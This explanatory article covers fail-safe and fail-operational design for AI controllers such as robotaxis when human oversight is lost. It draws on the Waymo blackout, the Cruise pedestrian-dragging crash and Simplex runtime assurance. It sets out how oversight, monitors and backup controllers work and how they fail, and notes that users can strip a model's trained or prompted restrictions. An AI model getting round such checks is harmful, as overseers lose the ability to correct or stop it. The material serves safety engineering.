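# Fail-safe and fail-operational design for AI controllers: what a learned system should do when human oversight is lost

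## What fail-safe, fail-operational and fail-secure mean

Fail-safe and fail-operational design are two ways of deciding in advance what a machine will do when something goes wrong with it. A fail-safe machine goes to a state in which it can do little harm, usually by stopping. A fail-operational machine keeps doing its job, at least for a stated time. Security engineers also use fail-secure design, in which locks and gateways refuse access when they break. Engineers developed these ideas for railways, aircraft and doors, and now have to choose among them for AI systems such as driverless cars and software agents. They must also set a default rule for what the system does when the people who oversee it, or the monitors that act for them, lose the ability to see what it is doing or to correct and stop it.

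### A blackout in San Francisco

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a power substation cut electricity to about 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco (Fortune, 2025), and traffic lights went dark across the city. The robotaxi company Waymo had roughly 1,000 driverless cars there, which treat a dark signal as a four-way stop. When a car's software cannot determine how to proceed, it sends a query to a remote operations team. According to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), the remote worker advises the car on the safest action but does not drive it, and the car typically proceeds on that advice.

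That day the arrangement was overloaded. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the company's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals. But some cars requested confirmation first, and so many requests came in at once that a backlog delayed the answers. Cars stood at intersections, or in the middle of them, with their hazard lights blinking. One resident counted five at the crossing outside his apartment. Mayor Daniel Lurie said the city had word of Waymos blocking some emergency vehicles, and he called the company's chief executive to get the cars off the road. Waymo suspended the service on Saturday evening and resumed it on Sunday afternoon.

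Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who works on the safety of self-driving vehicles, told Fortune that this was an "operational management failure", because the company could not help so many cars at once. He said it did not look like a software failure in the cars. Experts who spoke to Axios suspected instead that the blackout had taken down the cellular service between the cars and the remote team. In its account, Waymo blames the backlog and does not mention the network. The two problems need different fixes, but either would leave a car waiting at a junction with no answer.

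The remedies also differed. Waymo moved the default towards carrying on when it began sending its cars information about regional outages so that they could cross dark junctions "more decisively", which presumably means with fewer requests. Koopman thought the company should have withdrawn the cars as soon as the trouble began, which would move the default towards stopping early and out of the way.

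### The vocabulary of failure

Engineers had names for these options long before robotaxis, and much of the careful work on defining them comes from computing. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) distinguishes three terms that people tend to mix up: fault, error and failure. A fault is the cause of an error, such as a worn contact or a programming mistake. An error is the wrong internal state that the fault produces. A failure occurs when an error makes the service that users receive depart from correct service, which many errors never do.

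Since no designer can rule out failure, the taxonomy also classifies how systems fail. Avižienis and colleagues call a system fail-controlled if it fails only in the ways its specification describes and only to an acceptable extent. A fail-stop (or fail-halt) system fails only by halting. Lift brakes work this way. Cable tension holds them off the rails, so if the cable breaks, they grip the rails and hold the cabin in place. A system that halts is fail-passive if its output freezes at a constant value, like a control valve that keeps its last position when it loses its air supply. It is fail-silent if it produces no output, like a steering motor that drops to zero torque so that a duplicate motor does the steering.

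Their definition of fail-safe instead concerns the consequences of failure. A system is fail-safe if its failures are, to an acceptable extent, all minor ones, meaning that the harm from each is about as large as the benefit of correct service. In a catastrophic failure, the harm is orders of magnitude greater. The old railway semaphore signal is the textbook example. A cable holds the arm up at "clear". If the cable breaks, gravity pulls the arm down to "danger" and the trains stop. This causes delays, but an arm stuck at "clear" could cause a collision.

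That definition does not require the system to stop, and stopping is not enough to meet it. A robotaxi that halts in front of a fire engine is fail-stop, but the harm it causes may far exceed the value of the ride.

Usage outside computing is untidy. Stolte, Ackermann and colleagues (2021), in *A Taxonomy to Unify Fault Tolerance Regimes for Automotive Systems*, went through the literature on cars and found "fail-operational" applied to systems that keep a core function going only until they reach a safe state, to systems that continue at full function indefinitely, and in one publication to any system whose faults do not lead to a safety-related situation. They even cite authors for whom "fail-safe" means designed not to fail. Their own proposal is more exact. Take a particular combination of faults, f, and define the system's operability o(f). It equals 1 if the system is in a safe state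 and still provides its function, 0 if it is in a safe state without providing the function, and −1 otherwise. A safe state is one in which the system poses no unreasonable risk. The regimes follow:

- fail-operational: o(f) = 1, with performance at least as good as that of a healthy system;
- fail-degraded: o(f) = 1, with performance below that level, as when a damaged engine drops into "limp home" mode and the trip continues slowly;
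- fail-safe: o(f) = 0;
- fail-unsafe: o(f) = −1.

Stolte and colleagues give the example of a car with electronic steering and two motors, A and B. Motor A develops a fault and stops producing torque. Considered alone, motor A is fail-safe, because it has stopped working in a defined and harmless way. The steering as a whole is fail-operational if motor B can supply all the torque the car needs. If B can supply only part of it, but enough to drive safely, the steering is fail-degraded. The label therefore depends on how much of the machine is being described. It also depends on which faults are considered. Car engineers often assume that only one fault occurs at a time, but Stolte and colleagues point out that the whole system loses the label if even one combination of faults is not covered.

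In automatic landing, the right response to a fault can depend on the aircraft's height. The US Federal Aviation Administration's guidance *Airworthiness Approval of Airborne Systems used for Takeoff, Precision Approach, Landing* defines a fail-operational system as one that can complete the specified phases of an operation after any single component fails, once the aircraft has passed a designated point. For landings in very poor visibility, that point may be the "alert height". If a redundant part of the landing system fails above this height, the crew breaks off the approach and climbs away. If the same part fails below it, the system finishes the landing, because climbing away is then more dangerous.

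The FAA also uses "fail-passive" in its own sense, for a system whose failure causes no significant deviation from the flight path or attitude. The autopilot may disconnect, and a pilot then takes over.

Safety and security can conflict when an electric lock loses power. A fail-open lock releases, which lets people escape a fire and firefighters enter, but also lets a thief in. A fail-secure, or fail-closed, lock stays locked, which keeps the thief out but means the people inside need another exit. A fire officer would also call the fail-open lock fail-safe, so the same behaviour can have an approving or disapproving name depending on which harm the speaker has in mind. A network filter that passes all traffic after a crash is also fail-open. Avižienis and colleagues list availability versus safety and availability versus confidentiality among the conflicts that can force a trade-off.

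| Regime | What happens after the failure | Physical example | What it relies on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fail-safe | The system reaches a state without unacceptable harm, usually by stopping | Railway signal arm drops to "danger" | Gravity, and drivers who obey the signal |
| Fail-stop (fail-halt) | Activity ceases | Lift brakes grip the rails | Someone to free the passengers |
| Fail-passive | Output stays constant; in aviation, no significant deviation | Valve keeps its last position; autopilot drops out without a lurch | An operator or pilot who takes over |
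| Fail-silent | Output ceases altogether | Steering motor goes to zero torque | A second motor |
| Fail-degraded | The function continues at lower performance | Engine in "limp home" mode | A driver or controller that adapts |
| Fail-operational | The function continues in full | Automatic landing below the alert height | Spare parts that the same fault has not reached |
| Fail-secure (fail-closed) | Access stays shut | Lock holds without power | Another way out |
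| Fail-open | Access stays open | Lock releases without power | Some other guard against intruders |

Fail-deadly systems, in which loss of command leads to or permits an attack, belong to nuclear strategy and stand outside this list.

### When the machine works and its supervision fails

Several entries in the last column are people. A fail-passive autopilot is acceptable because a pilot is there to take over, and a stopped lift is acceptable because a technician will come. Some of the definitions that Stolte and colleagues collected explicitly require a fail-safe system to stay in its safe state until somebody takes a further step, such as an external reset. When oversight is lost, those people are no longer available, even though the machine may be working perfectly.

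On 31 March 2026, more than a hundred cars of Apollo Go, the robotaxi service of the Chinese company Baidu, froze simultaneously in Wuhan, some of them on overpasses and elevated roads, and passengers were trapped for up to two hours (Gioino, 2026). Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026) reports that local police attributed the stoppage to the system. To a bystander this would have looked much like the San Francisco incident, but the Wuhan cars had stopped delivering correct service because something in Baidu's system broke, which is the event the regimes in the table are meant to handle. In San Francisco, if Koopman is right, the cars did roughly what their designers had intended, and the organisation behind them could not keep up.

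Whether the San Francisco case counts as a failure depends on where one draws the boundary of the system. In *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, Manheim and Homewood (2025) use the example of an automated production line with a human inspector at the end. The line and the inspector can be described as two systems, one overseeing the other, or as a single system that includes a person. They treat this choice as a management decision that affects how the operation is run. The same choice applies to a robotaxi fleet. If the system is the whole company, including its cars and remote staff, then it failed in December 2025, even though each car was working properly as a component.

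If the system is the car, the remote staff's advice is a service it receives from outside. In the taxonomy of Avižienis and colleagues, a provider's failure appears to the recipient as an external fault, so loss of oversight is an external fault to the car. However, an external fault leads to a failure only if the recipient's own service goes wrong as a result. A car that can drive without advice may go on driving correctly for hours with nobody watching. It then shows no error or failure, and nothing triggers a fail-safe response unless the designers have defined the absence of oversight as a fault in its own right and given the car a way to detect it.

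A sensible response to a fault can still depend on a human overseer who is no longer there. Manheim and Homewood describe a car that pulls to the side and awaits instructions when something is wrong. Its designers assumed that an observer would be present to notice. If the operator later uses the car for deliveries, with no passenger inside, that assumption may no longer hold, even though the software has not changed.

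### Sight, the power to intervene, and authority

Oversight, in the broad sense, is the ability of authorised people, or monitors acting for them, to see what a system does and to correct or stop it. Manheim and Homewood found that writers on management and on AI policy use "oversight" and "control" interchangeably or without clear definitions, and they propose distinguishing the two. They define control as operational measures that prevent failures, taken before or while the system runs, such as programmed limits, a person who approves each action, or a shutdown procedure. Control requires both observation and the capacity to act. Oversight, in their narrower sense, is the review and governance around control, which detects failures, repairs their effects or gives people reasons to avoid them. It can prevent a failure only by calling on some control, so an anomaly detector that alerts a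 human operator cannot prevent a failure if the operator has no means of intervening.

Their distinction separates two things that can be lost. The question of who is entitled to give orders, which computer security has long treated as a separate subject, adds a third.

Loss of sight means that the overseers no longer know what the system is doing. A failed video feed is an obvious example, but even a working feed does not guarantee that overseers can detect failures, which Manheim and Homewood consider the essential condition for all oversight. They give the example of language models that write changes to complex software. A person can watch every change as it appears and still not understand its effects, because often the programmers who maintain the software do not understand them either. Tests can catch some of the mistakes, but Manheim and Homewood do not consider real-time watching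 meaningful in this case.

When overseers lose the power to intervene, they still know what is happening but cannot act in time. Some machines are too fast for them, such as the electronics that meter fuel into an engine. Other overseers have only nominal power, like an employee whose job is to approve decisions that the computer has in effect already made. In San Francisco, according to Waymo, requests reached the company but staff could not answer them fast enough, so they could see some of what was happening but could not intervene in time. If the Axios experts were right about the cellular network, the company lost both sight and the ability to intervene.

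Rightful authority can be lost even when all the equipment for seeing and commanding works, because the wrong person is using it. Avižienis and colleagues distinguish administrators, who have the authority to manage, modify and repair a system, from intruders, who try to exceed whatever authority they have. They count corrupt insiders as well as hackers as intruders, and they accept that an authorised administrator may be incompetent or malicious. In their terms, a halt is a service shutdown if an authorised person orders it and an attack if an intruder causes it. The machine behaves the same way in both cases, so an observer can tell them apart only by knowing where the order came from and whether the sender was entitled to give it.

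The three losses are not equally easy for a controller to detect. When a connection breaks, the controller stops receiving messages. When a tired reviewer stops reading the logs, messages keep arriving and commands would still work. When a thief uses a valid password, every channel looks normal. Avižienis and colleagues distinguish signalled failures, which a detecting mechanism reports, from unsignalled ones, and they note that the mechanism can itself fail, either by raising a false alarm or by failing to raise a real one. For oversight, the first error is a false stop, in which the system halts although its overseers were there all along, and the second is a missed loss, in which oversight is gone but the system does not detect it.

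### What a learned system adds

The regimes in the table depend on knowing from a system's design how it will behave when it fails. For example, a drawing of a railway signal is enough to work out what the arm will do when the cable snaps. Stolte and colleagues say their definitions presume a sufficient specification of the system and a complete account of its technological limits. They work within functional safety, the branch of automotive safety that deals with malfunctioning electronics. A separate standard covers cars whose parts all work as built but whose intended behaviour is inadequate for the road.

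A learned system's behaviour comes from training on data or rewards, and no document lists what it will do in each situation. Engineers can measure its behaviour in conditions they have tried. For conditions unlike those, they may have a specification of what they want the system to do, but they cannot use it to predict what the system will do. Manheim and Homewood describe the same difficulty using control theory, in which controlling something requires a known system and sufficient feedback. A fuel injector meets both requirements. They think it is impossible to design controls that limit a system's failures when the context changes or nothing constrains its scope of action, at least until research on provable models of the world gives engineers something better than application-specific limits.

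Waymo's fleet provides some evidence of this on public streets. By August 2026 the company was deploying cars to 15 US cities, and The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) described them as continually meeting situations they had no script for. Two months earlier, Waymo had recalled nearly 4,000 robotaxis after several drove past ramp closures into construction sites (Miller, 2026, *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*). Those cars went ahead when they should have held back, whereas in the blackout unfamiliar conditions had made Waymo's cars wait too long. A person who knew only the rule for dark signals, or the rule that cars send a query when unsure, could not have predicted either failure.

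A driving program written entirely by hand would also encounter streets its programmers hadn't foreseen, and large programs often surprise the people who write them. With patience, though, programmers can trace which instruction ran and work out what it will do next time. Engineers working with a trained network mostly have to run more tests, and each test provides evidence about conditions similar to those tested.

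Avižienis and colleagues describe two ways a protective mechanism can fail. Its builders may have made it badly, or they may have assumed the wrong faults, for instance by expecting a component to fall silent when it instead keeps sending nonsense. The designers of a learned controller make an assumption of the second kind when they specify, as the default rule, that it will slow, park and wait once nobody is answering. They have usually checked this in circumstances they thought of, but a real loss of oversight is likely to come with a blackout, an earthquake or an attack, in conditions far from those in training.

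The assumption can also fail without an emergency. Developers shape a language model's behavior through further training and standing instructions in its prompt, and Manheim and Homewood count both as controls fixed in advance. A user who can rewrite the prompt or retrain the model can remove a restriction that worked when the developer tested it.

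## How a system is brought to a safe stop

A default rule such as "slow down, park and wait" requires a controller to find a place to stop, get there, and keep the machine there without causing new harm. A lift brake or a signal arm avoids most of this difficulty because springs or gravity move it to its safe position. A car or an aircraft needs working sensors, power and steering until it comes to rest, and some machines need attention long after that.

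### Two conditions

Control engineers can state exactly when a system can still be brought to a safe stop. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) calls a state allowed if it violates no safety rule at that instant. A car heading for a wall is in an allowed state until it touches the wall, but if it is two feet away and doing 100 miles per hour, it will hit the wall whatever anyone does. The paper therefore defines a smaller set of safe states, from which a given controller can keep the system within the allowed states forever.

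Write A for the set of allowed states and B for a "backup set" inside A, such as the states in which a car is standing still somewhere harmless. Let φ(t, x) be the state that the system reaches if it starts in state x and the backup controller runs for t seconds. A safe stop from x then requires that:

1. B is not empty, and a system that enters B stays in B;
2. for some time T, φ(t, x) lies in A at every moment t from 0 to T, and φ(T, x) lies in B.

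The first condition guarantees that the system has somewhere to stop, and the second guarantees that it can get there. The second is practical to check because a computer only has to simulate the manoeuvre up to T, after which the first condition guarantees safety.

Hobbs and colleagues allow the backup controller to keep working inside B. A fixed-wing aircraft cannot stop in the air, so its backup set may be a circular flight path, and a spacecraft's may be a family of orbits that keep clear of its neighbours. A stricter reading makes sense when oversight is lost, because nobody knows when the overseers will return. The system should then be able to remain in B without anyone steering or supplying it. A parked car can do this, but a circling aircraft can do it only until its fuel runs low.

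The starting state x must be the state the system will be in when the backup controller takes over, which is some time after oversight is lost. Someone or something first has to notice the loss and make the switch, and the old controller stays in charge until then. The path must also stay inside A during this delay.

### A car at 30 metres per second

Take a car travelling at 30 metres per second (108 km/h) that brakes at a steady 3 m/s². It needs 30/3 = 10 seconds to stop, and in that time it covers 30²/(2 × 3) = 150 metres. Each second of delay before the brakes come on adds another 30 metres. The total distance D is

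D = v·d + v²/(2a),

where v is the speed, d the delay and a the deceleration. If a stationary obstacle is closer than D, the car is already outside the safe set, although it has not touched anything yet.

| Delay before braking | Stopping distance at 3 m/s² | Stopping distance at 6 m/s² |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 150 m | 75 m |
| 1 s | 180 m | 105 m |
| 3 s | 240 m | 165 m |
| 10 s | 450 m | 375 m |

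Braking twice as hard halves the braking distance but doesn't change the distance travelled during the delay. Halving the speed helps more, because it reduces the braking distance at 3 m/s² to 37.5 metres and the distance travelled in each second of delay to 15 metres. A controller that detects signs of a possible problem with its link can therefore shorten the stopping distance considerably by slowing down before the problem is confirmed.

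A car stopped in its lane on a motorway may be hit from behind, even though it counts as safe in the equations because its speed is zero and nothing changes from then on. In an analysis that the robotaxi company Cruise (2024) filed with California regulators, the engineering firm Exponent cites research in which drivers took about 2 to 3 seconds to respond to an unexpected hazard at night. At 30 metres per second, a following car travels 60 to 90 metres before its driver brakes, and then needs another 75 metres to stop, even if it brakes at 6 m/s². If the stopped car is just beyond a bend, the driver may not see it in time.

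Whether a stop is safe depends on the surrounding traffic as well as the car, so the set of allowed states A has to cover both. For example, a stationary car may be in A on a hard shoulder but not in a fast lane. The length of the stop also matters, because a lane that is empty now may be an ambulance's route in ten minutes.

### Machines that a stop does not make safe

Nuclear reactors show how much work can remain after a successful shutdown. To end the chain reaction, control rods drop into the core. In many designs magnets hold the rods up, so a power cut releases them and gravity does the rest. Rods can still jam, for instance after an earthquake, and designers typically arrange for only some of them to be necessary. But even when every rod drops, the radioactive products in the fuel keep decaying and giving off heat. A textbook approximation named after the physicists Katharine Way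 and Eugene Wigner gives this decay heat P as a fraction of the earlier full power P₀:

P/P₀ ≈ 0.062 × [t^(−0.2) − (t + t₀)^(−0.2)],

where t is the time since shutdown and t₀ the time for which the reactor had been running, both in seconds. For a reactor that has produced 3,000 megawatts of heat for a year, the formula gives roughly 180 megawatts one second after shutdown, 30 after an hour, 13 after a day and 7 after a week. Thirteen megawatts can boil away about 500 tonnes of water a day.

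The shut-down reactor thus meets the first condition only while its cooling works. At Three Mile Island in 1979, the reactor had shut down, but it lost coolant and part of the core melted. Newer plants are designed to go longer without intervention. Westinghouse designed its AP1000 reactor to need no operator action for 72 hours after an accident, using cooling that relies on natural forces. This safe state has a time limit, so whoever sets the default rule has to consider whether help will arrive in time.

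Spacecraft have the opposite problem, because their usual safe state is a good one but they must not enter it at certain moments. When a probe detects a fault, it normally goes into safe mode: it shuts down whatever it does not need, turns its solar panels towards the Sun and waits for instructions. This works because a spacecraft can coast for weeks without harm. During orbit insertion, however, the engine has to fire at the right time and for long enough, or the probe flies past the planet. When Cassini reached Saturn in 2004, its engine burn lasted 96 minutes and a radio signal took 84 minutes to reach Earth. If the probe had stopped the burn to wait for instructions, it would have missed its chance before they arrived. Mission designers therefore suppress safe mode during such a burn and program the spacecraft to continue through faults that would normally halt it.

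Aircraft have similar exclusions. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) pulls F-16 fighters out of dives. According to Hobbs and colleagues, its recovery manoeuvre must not activate during landings or aerial refuelling, or when the aircraft is flying too slowly. A violent pull-up beside a tanker aircraft could cause a collision. The designers ranked "do no harm" and "do not interfere" above "prevent collisions", and Hobbs and colleagues consider this order critical to the system's acceptance.

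### The Simplex architecture

In May 2016, an F-16 student pilot passed out over Arizona in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds while the instructor shouted over the radio for the student to recover. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) rolled the wings level and pulled the aircraft up with less than 3,000 feet to spare.

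Auto GCAS is an example of runtime assurance, in which a simple, well-understood mechanism watches a controller that nobody can fully verify and overrides it when necessary. In the F-16 the unverified controller was a person. It can equally be a neural network. The classic design for runtime assurance is the Simplex architecture, which works as follows at every control step, perhaps ten times a second:

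1. The primary controller, which may be a learned system, proposes an action.
2. A checker, called the decision module, uses a model of the machine to predict the state that this action would lead to.
3. The checker tests whether the backup controller could still keep the machine safe from that state.
4. If it could, the checker lets the action through unchanged. If not, the checker discards the action and the backup controller takes over.

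The test in the third step is the switching condition. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) defines this condition in terms of recoverable states, which are a subset of the allowed states. If the backup controller takes over in a recoverable state, the system will always stay in recoverable states under its control.

The guarantee follows by induction. If the machine is in a recoverable state and the checker accepts the proposed action, the next state is also recoverable, because that is what the checker tested. If the checker rejects the action, the backup controller acts, and the next state is recoverable by definition. A machine that starts in a recoverable state therefore stays in recoverable states, whatever the primary controller proposes. Engineers can retrain the primary controller without repeating the proof, although Hobbs and colleagues caution that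 runtime assurance is no substitute for some confidence in that controller.

In the earlier example, a checker that runs every tenth of a second has to allow for the 3 metres the car covers between checks, so the brakes have to come on by the time a wall is about 153 metres away. More generally, *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* describes a common technique of shrinking the recoverable region by a margin that depends on how fast the state can change and how long each time step is.

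The hard part is finding the recoverable states of a complicated machine. Engineers can calculate them in advance, which makes the check fast but usually leaves out many safe states, so the backup controller intervenes too often. Or they can have the computer simulate the stopping manoeuvre at each step, as Auto GCAS does. Simulation handles changing surroundings better, but Hobbs and colleagues note that its predictions become more sensitive to noise as the manoeuvre gets longer. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction* (2026) finds the same trade-off in recent designs. Precomputed conditions that look only one control period ahead take little computing time, but they become conservative when the certificates behind them are restrictive. Some designs that verify commands while the machine is running fall back on a stored safe plan if the check takes too long.

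Designers also have to decide when to return control to the primary controller. If it regains control as soon as the danger passes, the system may switch back and forth between the two controllers, which can make it unstable even when each controller is stable alone. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) therefore uses a dwell time, a minimum period for which the backup controller must keep control so that the machine can settle. Some other designs hold the machine until a human operator has investigated the problem and reset it, but if loss of oversight triggered the switch, that operator may be unavailable.

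In its basic form, Simplex reacts only to physical danger ahead, so losing oversight would not trigger it while a car is driving well. The designer only has to add the loss of oversight as a second reason to switch. The backup controller can then take over safely whenever the link breaks, because the checker has kept the machine in recoverable states. In this way, runtime assurance can meet both conditions for a safe stop throughout a journey.

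*Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that the original Simplex design protects only against faults in the complex controller, and that its safety guarantee holds only if the two trusted parts, the backup controller and the decision module, execute correctly. Both parts also need accurate information about where the machine is and what is around it.

### When the checker relies on learned perception

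An F-16 can compare its position with a stored terrain map, but a car has to recognise pedestrians, lane markings and other vehicles, and in practice it uses neural networks to do so. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) separates the two kinds of knowledge that a checker uses. The domain model describes how things move, including braking, friction and reaction times, and engineers can write and verify it by hand. The local model describes what is currently around the machine. If a learned perception system builds the local model, that model may be wrong, and the checker may then reach wrong conclusions even though its reasoning is correct.

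Bloomfield and Rushby divide guarded systems into two classes. In an "assuredly guarded" system, the checker does not use AI. Their example is a drone that must stay inside a fixed block of airspace, where a conventional navigation system can detect a violation and a conventional guidance system can correct it. In an "unassuredly guarded" system, such as most designs for self-driving cars, the checker depends on machine learning. The Simplex proof then holds only if the perception is right, and nobody can currently show this to the standard of safety-critical engineering, which for fatal accidents is around one failure in a billion.

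One option is to give the checker its own, simpler perception system, such as a conventional collision detector that triggers emergency braking. Bloomfield and Rushby see several drawbacks. Forward collisions are only one of many hazards, and they cite a study that sorted 5.9 million accidents involving human drivers into 37 categories. Abrupt braking is an unattractive response to most of these. The primary controller also has to avoid safe manoeuvres that would trigger the emergency system, and may drive worse as a result. They acknowledge the opposing view that the variety of causes hardly matters in the last second, when braking and swerving are more or less the only options. However, someone would still have to show that the checker always chooses the right one.

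Designers can sometimes change the task instead. A shuttle bus on its own closed track does not need to recognise pedestrians and cyclists in mixed traffic, so conventional equipment may be enough to safeguard it. This option is hardly available for a robotaxi, because its business depends on driving on ordinary streets.

More recent proposals accept learned perception and try to contain its errors. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) proposes that large AI models describe the scene as an explicit list of objects, positions and relations, which ordinary software can then check. A Simplex arrangement would safeguard the system while it runs. The paper concedes that problems from sensor noise, partial views and unfamiliar conditions carry over into the list. It therefore proposes that each component pass on its uncertainty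 and report "unknown" when its assumptions no longer hold, so that the checker does not treat a guess as a fact. This should help when the perception system is unsure, but a system that is confidently wrong will not report "unknown". The paper offers a research agenda for that problem, not a tested solution.

A backup manoeuvre can be dangerous if the system acts on wrong information. The designers of Auto GCAS worried that if the navigation unit failed, the system might roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground, so they require the system not to intervene when a subsystem it depends on has failed. Cruise's robotaxis had no working equivalent of this protection on the night of 2 October 2023.

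### The Cruise collision

At about 9.29 that evening, a human-driven Nissan hit a pedestrian on a crossing in downtown San Francisco and carried her forward. She then fell into the path of a Cruise robotaxi in the next lane. According to Exponent's reconstruction in the Cruise filing, she landed there 0.78 seconds before the robotaxi reached her, when it was 6.55 metres away and travelling at 18.4 miles per hour (8.2 metres per second). That was the last moment at which a braking command could have prevented the contact.

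The car began to brake 0.25 seconds before the impact, about half a second too late, and travelled more than four metres during that delay. It hit the woman at 18.6 miles per hour. Exponent concluded that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her too, though earlier braking might have made the impact less severe. The car's software had tracked both the woman and the Nissan and predicted their paths, but its planning did not account for a possible collision between them.

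The car then did further harm by trying to reach a better place to stop. Fortune (2024) reported that it stopped, misclassified the accident as a side-impact collision, and started to pull over with the woman pinned between its wheels. It dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres). She survived with severe injuries. Carrier Management (2024) reported that Exponent traced the manoeuvre to three errors: the car did not detect where she was, misjudged which part of it had hit her, and got its own location wrong.

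Moving out of traffic is a sensible default after a minor collision, such as a scraped door. Here the car was already in the least harmful position available to it, and it moved because of a rule intended to make the stop safer. The decision to move depended on perception that had just failed, in a situation very unlike normal driving, which is the kind of situation where a backup manoeuvre is most likely to be needed.

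Human supervision did not prevent the dragging either. One remote assistance worker saw the car "already pulling over to the side", according to an internal interviewer's notes cited in the law firm Quinn Emanuel's investigation for Cruise. The worker had no time to intervene, even if intervention was possible in principle. California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permit on 24 October, accusing the company of failing to tell it about the pull-over. Quinn Emanuel found that the company's leaders had known about the pull-over by the morning after the crash. They had tried to show officials the full video without pointing out the dragging, and connection problems probably kept some officials from seeing the video properly.

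In November 2023 Cruise recalled the software in 950 vehicles. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025), the closing summary of the US road-safety regulator's investigation, says a defect in the collision detection subsystem could make the car try to pull over when it should stay still, for instance after hitting a pedestrian low on the ground. Cruise told the regulator that with the new software the car would have remained stationary on 2 October. The update corrects the response to one kind of crash, but the general choice between staying put and moving aside still depends on the car's assessment of what has happened, and a wrong choice is dangerous either way.

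### The minimal risk condition and the rules

When a driverless car cannot or should not continue its trip, it should end up in a "minimal risk condition". The term comes from J3016, the standard in which the engineering association SAE International sets out the levels of driving automation. The 2021 edition defines it as a stable, stopped condition to which a user or the automated system brings the vehicle to reduce the risk of a crash. At Level 3, a person has to be ready to take over when the system signals. At Level 4, the system must be able to reach the minimal risk condition by itself. The standard permits a stop in the current lane as well as a move to the shoulder.

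The definition measures risk by the likelihood of a crash, so a robotaxi that blocks the exit of a fire station with its hazard lights on could satisfy it. Under the stricter conditions above, that car has not reached a safe state. Bloomfield and Rushby mention that San Francisco has reported dozens of incidents in which robotaxis interfered with emergency responders, and they include such interference among the hazards a guard should cover.

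UN Regulation No. 157, which took effect in 2021, covers cars that keep their lane automatically while a driver sits ready to take over. When the system needs the driver, it warns them. If the driver does not respond, the system generally waits at least ten seconds from the warning before it begins a "minimal risk manoeuvre", in which it slows the car at no more than about 4 m/s² and switches on the hazard lights. A car travelling at 30 m/s covers 300 metres in ten seconds, so the wait is acceptable only because the system keeps driving. The regulation does not cover what a car should do when it loses contact with a remote overseer, because the overseer it deals with is in the driver's seat.

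Under a 2021 amendment to Germany's Road Traffic Act, a car with an autonomous driving function must put itself into a minimal risk condition if its radio link to the human "technical supervisor" breaks, or if somebody gains unauthorised access to the link. Loss of oversight is therefore enough reason to stop, even when the car is driving well. A regional failure of the mobile network could bring every such car in the area to a stop at about the same time.

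### The San Francisco power cut in Waymo's own figures

In the blackout of December 2025, some Waymo cars stopped without physical difficulty and then stood waiting for answers from remote staff. According to Waymo's filing to the California Public Utilities Commission (Waymo, 2026), 829 of its cars spent some time in the area without power between noon and 11 pm on 20 December. The first traffic signals went dark around noon, but the cars had no notable trouble for hours. At about 5 pm, requests for confirmation rose far above normal and answers slowed. At about 5.55 pm, Waymo suspended the service and sped up its efforts to park cars or call them back to the depot.

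The commission counts a "stoppage event" whenever a car stands for 120 seconds or more and cannot proceed without outside assistance. Waymo logged 1,593 such events in the affected area during those eleven hours. In more than 96 per cent of them, the car drove on by itself, and staff or others had to retrieve the rest manually. Waymo points out that the count includes stops caused by congestion or by other drivers, and that some of the cars it retrieved were parked out of the way of traffic.

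SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, gives a harsher account in its summary of a March 2026 hearing with officials and company representatives. It says more than 1,500 robotaxis stalled, which cannot be right if 829 were in the area. The figure is probably the number of stops. The two accounts agree closely on retrievals, since SFCTA reports at least 63 and Waymo reports slightly under 4 per cent of 1,593 stops. SFCTA also reports that at least three cars hindered emergency services, which Waymo's filing does not mention. An ambulance was delayed by 40 minutes, and firefighters were blocked on the way to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the blackout.

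So the 96 per cent shows that nearly all the cars were in working order, but it is a poor measure of how much harm they did while stopped, because a car that drives away after half an hour in a junction counts as resolved. At the hearing, Waymo declined to disclose how long its disabled cars had obstructed traffic, or how many remote operators it had for each car.

A car waiting at a dark junction does not meet the first condition, because it needs an answer from a person before it can leave a place where it causes harm. Waymo confirms that it designed the cars to wait until a remote worker has dealt with their request, "which usually happens promptly", so that they don't enter a junction wrongly. This rule worked while dark junctions were rare.

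The stalled cars also made it harder for other cars to stop well. A commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society notes that some robotaxis were blocking others, so staff might have had to free particular cars first. That is difficult if the software and the remote staff treat each car as independent. A car that could reach a parking space if it stopped alone may have no route to one when fifty cars stop. The wider harm from many machines stopping at once is a separate problem from whether any one of them can stop safely.

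Waymo now sends its cars information about outages. It also alerts staff to sudden rises in requests about dead traffic signals so that they can react sooner. Both changes make a repeat of the backlog less likely. The filing does not describe a new rule for what a car should do when its request goes unanswered.

### Stops in 2026

After Baidu's stoppage in Wuhan in March 2026, Waymo had two more episodes in the San Francisco area. On 4 July, heavy traffic after fireworks at the Golden Gate Bridge trapped dozens of its cars near the Presidio, according to The Machine Record's incident registry entry, *Dozens of Waymo robotaxis were stranded in heavy post-fireworks traffic*. Some ran out of power and needed towing. *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4* (Popa, 2026) reports that the discharged cars blocked traffic. The registry lists no injuries.

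Waiting had used up the charge needed to move out of the way. A car with a charged battery can sit in a queue and still pull over later, but each hour of delay drains the battery, and eventually the car is no longer in a recoverable state. Control engineers already have a way to handle this. In an example of one spacecraft approaching another, Hobbs and colleagues treat remaining fuel as part of the system's state, like position and velocity, and require that it never run out. A robotaxi's switching condition could include a similar reserve of charge, so that the car leaves the road while it still can.

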